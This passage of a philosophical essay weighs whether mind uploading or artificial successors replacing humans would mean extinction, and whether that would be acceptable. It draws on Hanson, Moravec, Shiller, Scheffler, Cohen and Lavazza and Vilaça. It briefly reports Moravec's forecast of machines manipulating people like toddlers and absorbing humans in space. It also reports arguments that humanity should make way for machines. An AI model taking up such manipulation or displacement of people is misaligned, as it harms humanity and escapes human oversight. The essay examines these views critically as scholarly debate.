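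Sauchelli also considers extending "us" to any organism suitably related to *Homo sapiens*, so that our evolved descendants would count. Transhumanists who hope to upload can't accept this definition, because they would have to say that humanity had gone extinct while they were still alive. Sauchelli doubts that any AI qualifies, at least of the current kinds, because he isn't convinced that digital systems can have the kind of consciousness our identity involves.

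His argument is weakest where it moves from what kind of thing each of us is to who belongs to "us". If being the right kind of mind were enough, conscious beings in another galaxy who had never heard of us would be some of us too, and humanity could survive through them after everyone on Earth had died. Requiring a shared history would exclude them, but membership would then depend on that history rather than on the theory of what a person is. An upload has a much closer historical connection to us than an AI trained on human writing does, since it remembers a particular childhood because somebody lived through it.

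Sauchelli points out that if our survival depends on memory, as the psychological view holds, an event that broke the causal chains behind everyone's memories would also be an existential risk. *Homo sapiens* might still have eight billion healthy members the next morning, but none of them would be the people who were alive before the event.

### Eight billion scans

Suppose technicians scan all eight billion people on one day, destroying every brain, and start one accurate upload of each person. No biological humans or stored embryos remain, so this is terminal extinction for *Homo sapiens*, whatever we think about uploads. The table shows what else has happened.

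| What the uploads are | Who has died | Who exists now | Is it final extinction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscious, and the same people as before | Nobody | The original eight billion people | No |
| Conscious, but different people | Eight billion people | Eight billion new people | No, if the uploads count as successors |
| Not conscious | Eight billion people | Nobody | Yes, unless something unconscious can be a successor |

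If the optimist is right that people survive uploading, universal uploading would end the human species without anyone dying. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, distinguishes Going Extinct, the process by which a species disappears, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. The process normally consists of deaths, but here the state would come about without them. This is possible because, as Sauchelli explains, most psychological theories allow a person to stop being human without ceasing to exist.

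The pessimist would consider the day everyone uploaded the worst in history, yet humanity might still have continued. Finneron-Burns observes that people often talk about humanity as something that would remain the same even if others replaced every person alive. In about a century, nearly everyone alive now will be dead anyway, and other people will be speaking our languages and running our hospitals. The scans would make this replacement happen in a day.

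A pessimist could answer that one generation ordinarily replaces another gradually. Children grow up among the people they will replace, whereas the uploads would never have met their originals. But contact between generations seems to matter mainly because it passes on knowledge and affection. Frick's isolated generations lose so much because each knows nothing about the last. The uploads would know everything their originals knew and love the same people. So plausibly the community would continue, even if every member were new.

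Each upload would also mistakenly believe that it had lived before the scan, so eight billion people could have died and nobody left would know.

If the uploads are not conscious, the world might look just as busy. The uploads would trade, compose music and say that they had survived, but nobody would benefit. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines a similar society, full of complex and intelligent structures but without anyone who is conscious or whose welfare matters, and calls it "a Disneyland with no children".

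Whether to call this final extinction depends on what counts as a successor. According to Torres, some writers require successors to have a moral status comparable to ours, which would presumably exclude machines that feel nothing. Bostrom's 2002 definition is less clear, because an unconscious society might still count as a kind of intelligent life. A later version that Sauchelli quotes refers to the potential for "future desirable development", and it is hard to see how development could be desirable if no one is there to enjoy it.

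No test of the uploads' behaviour could show which row of the table was correct. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* treats the chance that uploads would not be conscious as a reason not to upload at all. A less demanding precaution would be for some people to stay biological. If even a few thousand did so and had children, a mistake about consciousness would still be a catastrophe, but some conscious people would remain.

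A world with only uploads might also move from terminal to final extinction more easily than ours. According to Scientific American, if uploads lived in a few giant cities, as Hanson expects, a few large bombs could kill them all, though fast minds might be better at preventing such disasters.

### When births stop

*Homo sapiens* could die out even if some people never uploaded. Suppose uploading becomes popular, and the people who prefer to stay biological have no children. The last of them might die about 120 years after the last birth. Optimists and pessimists about uploading would agree that these people had died natural deaths, but would still disagree about whether those who uploaded had survived. If the uploads ran at a thousand times human speed, they would experience 120,000 years between the last birth and the last death.

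Births might stop among the uploads as well. In his 1994 article, Hanson doubts that early builders could create a baby's brain from scratch, or scan a child's brain and correctly model how it develops. That would make it much harder to upload all eight billion people, since about a quarter of them are under 15. Even after builders solved this problem, he expects children to be a poor investment, because a copied adult can start work immediately.

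A world of uploads could then consist of the same people, or copies of them, for as long as it lasted. Although an optimist would say that humanity had escaped death, a lineage also needs new generations, and this world would have none after the last scan.

### Changing beyond recognition

Uploads could also alter themselves until they had little in common with us. If each version differed only slightly from the last, this would be a kind of pseudoextinction without any births. No one would notice at any stage that humanity had been replaced, and there might be no fact about when it happened.

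Hanson expects much less change. He argues that brains are too complicated to redesign, so uploads are unlikely to lose any large human capacity, although they might become less inclined towards art, sex or parenting. He thinks the features that support social life would last longest. But his forecast covers only the period before people learn to build human-level AI by other means or to modify minds substantially, so it gives little reassurance about a future lasting thousands of years.

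Values could change even if nobody edited a mind. In Hanson's account, uploads who accept low wages and don't mind copying themselves come to outnumber those who want leisure. The same selection would favour uploads who are calm about being ended.

Uploads' values could come to differ greatly from ours even as their population grew and no outsider replaced anyone. Someone who thinks humanity is a set of values might call that extinction, but this seems too strict. Most people in medieval Europe had very different beliefs about work, God and obedience, yet we say that their humanity changed rather than died out, because each generation learned from the one before and argued with it. Uploads who came to accept hard lives in the same way would still belong to that history, even if we disliked the result. The case is different if their employers had rewritten them to be content.

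### A few people copied many times

Hanson forecasts that nearly all uploads might come from a handful of people. In his example, a contract lawyer agrees to be copied if the copy can earn enough to make its life worth living, and an investor lends the copy the price of its hardware. The copy already knows the job, so it can start at once. The lawyer and her copies keep agreeing to more copies until wages fall to the lowest level they will accept. Lawyers who want higher pay lose their work, and her copies come to make up a large share of contract lawyers.

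Hanson thinks billions of copies of the first few dozen people uploaded might fill almost every kind of job if scanning a new brain costs far more than copying an existing upload, or if early uploads run very fast and gain a long lead in experience. In his later work, he expects most wages to go to about a thousand "clans", each made up of all the copies of one person. That is about one original for every eight million people alive today.

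Hanson doesn't expect people who stay biological to die out. He thinks they could live comfortably on their investments, and he advises those who don't want to be copied to expect "a rich but marginalized lineage". Their share of the population and its wealth would shrink, even while their total wealth grew. Most human lines would end only if these people also, for example, stopped having children or lost their property.

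If that did happen, the loss would be unlike anything in ordinary family history. When people have children together, their family lines mix, so after enough generations, anyone who still has living descendants is likely to be an ancestor of almost everyone. Copying doesn't mix lines. A trillion uploads made from a thousand people would still come from only those thousand, and the other lines would survive in them only through what the originals had learned from other people.

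The distinction between terminal and final extinction doesn't capture this loss. If some biological people remained, neither kind of extinction would have happened. If none remained, the extinction would be terminal but not final, just as it would be if all eight billion people had left conscious uploads. Someone who thinks of humanity as a community of many different people could still say that most of it was gone.

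Hanson argues that delaying uploading would make this concentration worse. Computers would keep getting cheaper in the meantime, so the first people scanned could make more copies and run them faster before anyone else was scanned. By his reasoning, a society that wanted many human lines to continue among the uploads should hope the technology arrives while copying is still expensive.

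## Would it be acceptable for successors to replace us?

If artificial minds replaced us, whether humanity had ended would depend partly on how we define "humanity". Whether we should let them replace us is a separate question, and some writers think we should.

### Mind children

In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, a synopsis of his book *Robot*, Moravec predicts that machines will outperform people in every essential role and could soon "displace us from existence". This doesn't alarm him much, because he regards the machines as our progeny. He thinks we should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute", after a comfortable retirement if we can arrange one.

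Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI research, answered the title question of *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994) with "Yes, but they will be our children." He expected people to replace worn-out parts of their bodies and brains until they had made themselves into machines, so he saw little sense in talking about "us" and "them". Although Minsky calls the robots children, people alive today might be among them, whereas the robots in Moravec's synopsis are new beings and the people are the parents who retire.

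Comparing our successors to our children gives us a reason to wish them well if humanity has to end, but it doesn't give us a reason to let them replace us. Parents usually hope their children will outlive them, but they would die whether or not they had children. Nobody thinks grandparents should die once they stop being useful. A species also doesn't age as a person does, since it can keep producing young members for as long as conditions allow.

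The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* objects that we can't judge whether the machines' world would be better than ours. A lemur-like ancestor could not have imagined a good human life and would be terrified in our world, yet it probably had more in common with us than we would have with the machines. This is a good reason to distrust confident descriptions of the machines' happiness, but human life may well be better than a lemur's even though no lemur could appreciate it.

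### Shiller's argument for making way

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues from the quality of the successors' lives and not from kinship. His reasoning can be set out in steps:

1. We will be able to create artificial minds that match natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing could satisfy.
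3. These creatures could therefore have much better lives than ours, and would make better use of the Earth's limited land, energy and materials.
4. When a fairly small sacrifice on our part would make the lives of later generations much better, we should make it, even if different beings would then exist.
5. We could bring humanity to an end at a comparatively low cost to ourselves.
6. Therefore we should engineer our own extinction and devote our resources to the artificial creatures.

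Shiller calls the conclusion the Artificial Replacement Thesis. He proposes that people have artificial children instead of biological ones, either all at once or over several shrinking generations. He rules out force and suicide. Anyone who wanted biological children could still have them, and he leaves open whether doing so would be wrong. He claims only that replacing ourselves would be the "good and decent thing" to do.

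Shiller defends the fourth step, which he calls the Future Beneficence Principle, by comparing it with a more familiar duty. Suppose we continue to warm the climate for our own economic gain, and people two centuries from now suffer for it. Different policies would have led to different people being born, so if the sufferers' lives are worth living, our choice hasn't made any of them worse off. Most of us still think the choice is wrong. Shiller infers that it is wrong because we chose a future with less well-being over one with more, and that we therefore also have reason to choose the better future when it requires a sacrifice.

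Another possible explanation of the climate case is that we owe future people a decent life, whoever they turn out to be. Causing floods and famines would violate that duty, but having ordinary human descendants with reasonably good lives would not. Shiller also points out that most large policies have both good and bad effects on the future, so we must give some weight to the good ones. But we can do that without thinking that future benefits are a good enough reason to have no descendants.

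Shiller considers three objections. The first is that imperfections make our lives deeper. He replies that designers could give the creatures whichever imperfections are good for them. The second is that we should improve human beings instead. He answers that building new minds will probably be easier than repairing ours, and that human bodies would still need a lot of food and space. The third is that we would lose diversity. He replies that artificial creatures could be far more varied than we are, and that a small number of people could remain to preserve diversity.

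His last reply weakens the case for extinction. One million people, each using as much as an average person does today, would need about one eight-thousandth of what eight billion use. The argument about resources might therefore support a much smaller human population, but it gives almost no reason to get rid of the last million.

Shiller's argument would also apply to the artificial creatures. Once they could design beings with much better lives, they should make way for them, and the replacements would stop only when no large improvement was possible. Uploads would have to make way too, since an accurate emulation of a jealous man would be jealous. Shiller says readers may treat the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions.

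### What the last generation would lose

Shiller's fifth step depends on the last human generation not minding too much. He sees no reason they must despair, since they would have one another and their artificial children for company.

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler gives a reason in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). He imagines, following P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, that everyone has become infertile. Nobody dies any earlier as a result, but Scheffler thinks many people would find their lives much emptier. A researcher looking for a cure for cancer or a teacher passing on a craft relies on later people to benefit from the work. We can usually live with knowing that we will die, but he doubts that we could live as confidently if we knew that no one would come after us. He concludes that, in that respect, the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival.

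Apart from the artificial children, this is very close to the peaceful ending Shiller recommends. If Scheffler is right, that ending could be very bad for the people who live through it, even if nobody harms them. But his claim is partly a prediction about how people would feel, and people may vary. We already know that humanity can't last forever, and few of us lose interest in our work because of it.

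The artificial children could greatly affect how much the last generation lost, depending on what they cared about and whether they were conscious. They might finish a mathematical proof or perform the last generation's music, but they would have no use for a cure for cancer. The last speakers of a language would want to know whether their successors would go on speaking it and enjoy its poems rather than just store them.

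### Keeping what already exists

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with something more valuable. He thinks we can value something as the particular thing it is, or for its special relation to us, and not only for the amount of value in it. He also briefly discusses the idea that we must accept some things as given instead of trying to shape everything. According to a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book that includes the essay, this bias is not absolute, so a large enough improvement could still justify a replacement.

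Shiller warns that attachment to our own species resembles biases in favour of our own race or sex. But we can want to keep what exists without thinking less of the alternative, just as a mother can refuse ever to exchange her son for a happier and cleverer boy without believing that the other boy matters less.

Cohen's view is harder to apply to Shiller's plan, which doesn't require anyone to give up an existing person. Everyone alive would live out their life, and the biological people who would have come after them don't exist yet, so nobody can conserve them. If the bias applies at all, it must apply to something that exists now and could outlast us, such as the species, a language or a tradition. Many of us cherish such things. Shiller could reply that a species is valuable only because of its members, and a conservative would then have to explain what there is to cherish in a species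 besides its members.

Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, offers a simpler explanation of why we should keep valuable things. We become attached to things that are part of our lives, and losing them is painful, so we have a reason to prefer a thing that somebody is attached to over one that nobody is. This gives us a reason to preserve humanity as long as people care about it. But if attachment were the whole explanation, that reason would weaken whenever people stopped caring. Artificial companions could raise children not to mind being the last of their kind, and the case for preserving humanity would weaken with each generation. Anyone who finds that disturbing probably thinks, like Cohen, that humanity is worth keeping for reasons beyond our feelings about it.

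Cohen's bias might also count against changing people who already exist. In *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) consider whether the bias creates a new difficulty for enhancement. If it does, Minsky's gradual conversion of people into machines faces a similar objection, even if everyone survives it.

### Successors as insurance

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, think that human beings have great intrinsic value and that we should try to prevent our extinction rather than make way for successors. If a ruined climate or an incurable virus were going to kill us all anyway, they would want machines to carry on as much of that value as they could.

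Lavazza and Vilaça take as their model Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother hopes that a robot can replace her dying daughter by learning to behave exactly as the girl does. They imagine robots that observe a person's voice, habits, tastes and affections, and receive the person's memories as stories, images and sounds. Other robots would have an average human psychology and not copy any particular person. Lavazza and Vilaça replied to another critic, Walter Glannon, that they are not proposing mind uploading, which they consider difficult to achieve. Their robots would have to rely on what an observer could learn about a person, and would probably miss a great deal, as the digital twins in the 2025 mega-study did.

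Lavazza and Vilaça accept that their robots would probably not be conscious as we are. They think the robots would still preserve part of what is valuable about humanity, because the robots could behave morally, keep gaining knowledge and perhaps restart life from chemicals, in the hope that this life would eventually produce conscious beings again.

In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Erler (2024) doubts that an unconscious world would be worth much. He asks how many of us would want to live extra years as something like a sleepwalker, even if we became brilliant writers or pianists. He also imagines a world of systems like DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero, each making new advances in its own field, with no conscious observer.

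Erler is right that this would be a very poor substitute for conscious life. But robots whose own existence had no value could still be worth building if they had a real chance of bringing back conscious beings. The case for building them would then rest almost entirely on that chance, and copying people's voices and tastes would matter much less.

Erler also thinks that Lavazza and Vilaça accept extinction too quickly, and that the effort of creating successors might be better used to prevent it. In their reply, *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors* (2024), Lavazza and Vilaça say that we can do both, just as people buy insurance while trying to avoid accidents. That is reasonable if creating successors would take few resources, but they don't estimate how many it would take. Lavazza and Vilaça had also suggested that a network of successors might be able to stop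 a hostile superintelligence. Erler points out that if friendly machines could protect the successors from it, we would expect them to protect us too. The reply doesn't fully answer this objection.

### Is this a form of eugenics?

Torres calls the project of replacing biological people with digital ones "digital eugenics". Twentieth-century eugenicists wanted some groups of people to dominate others, and Torres thinks advocates of posthuman successors go further, because they want an entirely new species to take over.

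The comparison to eugenics fits some proposals better than others. Lavazza and Vilaça expect that we could not build a robot for every person, so they ask whether the young should come first and whether to exclude criminals. If conscious experience is the main source of value, they suggest favouring people with the richest inner lives, such as artists or those who have suffered a great deal. Making these decisions would mean ranking people by their fitness to continue, which is very close to what eugenicists did. Shiller instead ranks all of us below beings who don't exist yet, and he forbids the compulsion that made eugenics notorious. His argument could still be wrong, but calling it eugenics doesn't identify which step is mistaken.

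Torres also says that support for replacing humanity is now close to mainstream in Silicon Valley, and gives several examples. In June 2025 Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, held a symposium in San Francisco about a "worthy successor", a posthuman intelligence so valuable that we would gladly let it determine the future. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier says he meets many people in AI who think a future without humans would be better. Spinney (2026), in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, reports that the host of a Silicon Valley dinner told guests from the AI industry that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically, since people could upload themselves instead.

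Other people Torres mentions hold different views. When Ross Douthat of the New York Times asked the investor Peter Thiel whether the human race should survive, Thiel hesitated, then said yes. He wants radically improved bodies and said he would rather keep his own than have a computer program that simulates him. Torres also includes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who signed up to have Nectome preserve his brain. But someone can hope to be uploaded without wanting everyone else to disappear. Torres's examples show that some people in the industry favour replacement, but not how many.

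### Are uploads better placed than new machines?

If optimists are right that people survive uploading, universal uploading wouldn't replace anyone. The same people would continue without their bodies, which Erler calls a "benign" form of extinction. Cohen's bias towards existing things would then strongly favour uploads over newly designed minds, because uploading would keep every person alive.

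Uploads also have an advantage over minds designed from scratch if we are unsure whether our successors would be conscious. A faithful emulation would copy the organisation of a brain that we know to be conscious, and Chalmers's replacement argument, if it works, applies to that kind of copy. A mind designed from scratch might work so differently that the argument would not apply to it. Shiller would prefer the new design because it could leave out our faults, but the more a designer changed, the weaker this evidence of consciousness would be.

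If uploads are only copies, it matters a great deal whether technicians scan people before or after they die. Scanning only people who have already died would kill nobody, and the uploads would remember their originals' friends and want to finish their originals' work. They would satisfy much of the concern Scheffler describes, probably better than strangers could. A designed machine could be programmed to care about the same things, but its care would not have developed through a person's life.

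Destroying healthy people to copy them would be much harder to defend than even Shiller's plan, which lets everyone live out their life and promises much better lives afterwards. On the pessimist's view, a destructive scan of a healthy woman would kill her and produce someone with the same character, faults and hopes. The copy might live longer, but someone who shares Cohen's view would see little reason to destroy an original for a replica of about the same value.

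The advantage uploads get from their memories may also fade. The New Atlantis argues that a mind that thought far faster and never forgot anything would soon have very little in common with the person it came from, much as an adult has little in common with the baby she once was. After a thousand years of such changes, an upload might care no more about our projects than a well-designed stranger would, and perhaps less.

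### Choice, pressure and force

Even a good result might not justify the way people brought it about. Shiller wants humanity to end through free choices about children, but that would require almost everyone to agree, generation after generation. If 99.9 per cent of people alive today had no children, the other eight million would still be more than enough to keep the species going. Someone who insisted on complete extinction would have to pressure these people or wait for them to change their minds.

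Competition could pressure people to upload without anyone planning it. If employers preferred uploads that worked a thousand times faster, a biological accountant might upload because she couldn't otherwise support her family. She would consent, but much less freely than someone who could comfortably refuse. If pessimists are right that people don't survive uploading, she would also have died. A guaranteed income for people who stayed biological would protect her better than a more detailed consent form.

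In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) proposed that robot companies pay taxes, governments distribute the money as pensions, and only humans vote. People who wanted to become powerful machines would have to give up their legal status as human beings, including their income, their vote and the right to live on Earth. In return, they would receive enough money to settle in space. Moravec thought voters might let each of them leave one copy on Earth, altered to prefer staying there.

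This would protect people who stayed biological, but only while they controlled the machines. Moravec expected companies to understand human psychology so well that they could steer people as adults steer toddlers. Voters might then give away their protections without realising that anyone had influenced them. He predicted that in space, where there would be no such protections, faster minds would routinely absorb humans who waited too long to convert. Some advocates of replacement argue that if we don't build our successors, someone else will. The New Atlantis calls such arguments thin, and they don't show that the result would be good.

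A small group might also impose the decision. Minsky asked who should decide what our mind children are like, and left the question open. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest letting an algorithm decide, because they think experts and voters would be too biased or too divided to choose in time. People could first vote on whether to use it. But somebody would still have to choose the data and define flourishing, which is what people disagree about most. If an emergency were going to kill everyone, an imperfect decision might be better than none. Without such an emergency, an expert's confidence that the successors would be happier could not entitle a few people to end humanity for everyone else.

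A mistake about consciousness would be the hardest to correct, because if unconscious machines replaced us completely, nobody would be left to notice it. Suppose that successors could flourish until a fixed date a million years from now, but that there is a 10 per cent chance they would feel nothing. Replacing ourselves now would then carry a 10 per cent chance of losing everything of value. Waiting a thousand years would give up only 0.1 per cent of the possible future, so it would be worthwhile if research in that time lowered the risk by even a tenth of a percentage point. If no research could ever lower the risk, keeping some conscious biological people would still limit the loss.

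### If some upload and others stay

A world where some people chose to upload and others stayed biological would avoid several of these dangers. Those who stayed biological would keep the species and its ways of life going. Their children could still decide to upload as adults, whereas someone whose brain had been destroyed could not change their mind.

Shiller could object that biological people would occupy resources that better-off minds could use. This objection is weak if there are few biological people, as with his token communities. It would be stronger if billions of people kept most of the Earth for themselves while conscious uploads were stored on disks because there weren't enough computers to run them.

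The two groups would also have to share power. If every upload had a vote, a politician could win an election by copying himself enough times. If no upload could vote, biological people would govern conscious beings who had no say. Governments could give all the copies of one person a single vote to share. That might work for copies made last week, but after ten years the copies could have different families and opinions, and each would have a good case for its own vote.

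Moravec's plan would separate uploads from biological people by sending the uploads into space. This might be safer for the people on Earth, but it would punish uploads for a choice that society had allowed them to make. A woman who uploaded because she was dying would lose her home and her vote, and could no longer live near her children. A fairer arrangement would limit copying, speed and the ownership of computers for everyone, and let uploads who accepted those limits stay. Biological people would then have to inspect and restrain minds much faster than their own, probably with the help of uploads they trusted.
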